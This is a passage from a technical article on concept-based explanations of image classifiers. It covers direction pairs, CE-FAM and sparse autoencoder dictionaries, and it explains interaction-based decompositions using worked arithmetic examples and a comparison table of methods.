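Its concepts also have no names. For a basketball photograph that the network took for volleyball, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic method to match six concepts to common English words. Even after they picked the best of three suggestions for each concept, the names were "balls", "jerseys", "rugby", "flexible", "volleyball" and "basketball". They themselves described the "rugby" concept as a man in a sports shirt and the "flexible" concept as limbs. The arithmetic would be exact with either set of names, but a reader would get a different explanation.

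The dictionary depends on how the autoencoder is trained. Dictionaries from autoencoders with different limits on the number of active concepts had stability scores of 0.70 to 0.76, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts remain uninterpretable, and leave open whether a network without them could be as accurate.

### Two methods for existing networks

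Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, leave the network unchanged and learn two directions for every concept. The decoding direction measures how strongly the concept is present at a position. The encoding direction is where the features move when the concept becomes stronger.

A concept's encoding direction, along which it changes the features, can differ from its decoding direction, which is used to read its strength from them. Suppose a concept of strength 3 adds 3·(1, 0) to the features and something unrelated adds 2·(1, 1), so the features are (5, 2). Their dot product with the encoding direction (1, 0) is 5 instead of 3. The decoding direction (1, −1) gives the correct strength, 5 − 2 = 3, because it cancels the unrelated part. The encoding direction is still needed to calculate how the concept affects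 the class score. If the class weights are (2, 0.5), each additional unit of the concept raises the score by 2.

The contribution of concept i at position p is the product of these two quantities:

C_pi = (w_c·ŝ_i)·(v_pi − v⁰_pi)

Here w_c is the class's weight vector, ŝ_i is the encoding direction and v_pi is the strength read at that position. The baseline v⁰_pi comes from an artificial set of features for which the network's prediction is as uncertain as possible and the detectors indicate neither the presence nor the absence of their concepts. If v⁰_pi were 1 in the example, the contribution would be 2·(3 − 1) = 4. The baseline gives the zero point a definite meaning, which the goatee detector in the face experiment lacked.

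The contributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, apart from a correction for imperfect training and an unexplained residual. Dividing the score this way requires a network that averages its final feature maps before a linear last layer. Doumanoglou and colleagues checked the direction pairs by altering photographs to raise a detector's output and recording how the features changed. About 90 percent of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that change.

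The concepts are again named afterwards. In one ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, 407 of 512 detectors matched a labelled concept, though an overlap of only 0.04 counted as a match. Of the 269 different labels, 165 were themselves scenes, and a "dining hall" concept would do little to explain why a photograph looks like a dining hall.

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) does train a second network, but only to supply the concepts. This network branches off from the classifier's feature maps and learns to imitate CLIP's image representation, which can be compared with any phrase, so the user can ask for "blue feather" without collecting labelled examples. Gradients of that concept's score show which of the classifier's channels most affect it. Kuroki and Yamasaki replace the 20 most important channels one by one with the layer's average value and record how much the class probability falls.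 The area under the resulting curve is the concept's contribution, which is negative if the probability rises.

These contributions don't add up to the score. Two concepts may depend on the same channels, and then both get credit for the same fall. The contributions also depend on rival classes, because they explain a probability after the softmax. It is uncertain whether the channels represent the right concept. On a ResNet-50, the highlighted region met the paper's standard for a correct one in 24.7 percent of cases, even when the evaluation took the best of four candidates. Two earlier methods did worse, at 19.9 and 11.4 percent.

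Kuroki and Yamasaki say that no ground truth exists for concept contributions, so they evaluate theirs only by looking at examples. They say that other methods also lack a quantitative measure, which makes validation difficult. One of their examples includes an intervention. The classifier had mistaken an indigo bunting for a goldfinch, and "yellow" had a large negative contribution to the correct class. When they masked the yellow regions, the classifier identified the bird correctly. This is good evidence that the contribution was right for that photograph, and a similar test on many photographs would be a reasonable substitute for ground truth.

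| Method | Source of concepts | Source of weights | Sum | Original network changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive explainer | The performer's filters or outputs, or separate detectors | A second network | Approximate | No, though the animal networks had special filters |
| Interpretable Basis Decomposition | Classifiers trained on labelled images | Fit to the class's weight vector | Exact with the residual included | No, if the last layer is linear |
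| MCD | Groups of directions in the features | The class's weight vector | Exact with the leftover component included | No |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions learned for completeness | Shapley values | Exact, but for accuracy over a dataset | No |
| FaCT | Sparse autoencoder | The network's own input-dependent weights | Exact | Yes |
| Direction pairs | Directions learned without labels | Class weights and encoding directions | Approximate without correction and residual | No |
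| CE-FAM | A branch that imitates CLIP | Fall in probability when channels are masked | None | No |

### Matching the network on masked inputs

All of these sums explain the network's output for the unmasked image. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that an explanation should also match the output when parts of the input are masked. Suppose a performer computes 6·beak·feathers, where each factor is 1 if the part is visible and 0 if it is masked. Contributions of 3 for the beak and 3 for the feathers match its score for a complete bird. With the beak masked, they predict 3, but the performer outputs 0. Jie Ren and Quanshi Zhang worked on both this paper and the 2019 explainer.

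Their alternative gives joint effects a term of their own. Let v(T) be the network's output when only the parts in the set T are visible. The interaction of a set S is

I(S) = Σ_(T⊆S) (−1)^(|S|−|T|)·v(T)

where |S| is the number of parts in S. Suppose the output is 0 with nothing visible, 1 with only the beak, 2 with only the feathers and 9 with both. The beak's own effect is 1, that of the feathers is 2, and their interaction is 9 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 6. To get the output for any masked version, one adds up the effects of all sets that are still fully visible. Nothing has to decide how much of the 6 belongs to the beak. Shapley values would split it equally, for totals of 4 and 5.

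The match on all masked versions follows from algebra and would hold for an untrained network too. The substantial claim is that a few of these interactions are enough to closely reproduce a trained network's outputs, which would make the list short enough to read. Calculating all the interactions takes 2^n runs of the network for n parts, or more than 10^15 for a photograph divided into 50 patches. The results also depend on what replaces the masked parts, and a person has to name each set of patches.

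For a handful of named parts, the computation is negligible. The removal test on dogs deleted the filters of one part at a time. Testing every combination of five parts would take only 32 runs through the performer's final layers, and would show how much of the score depends on an eye and an ear together, which a list of single contributions cannot express.
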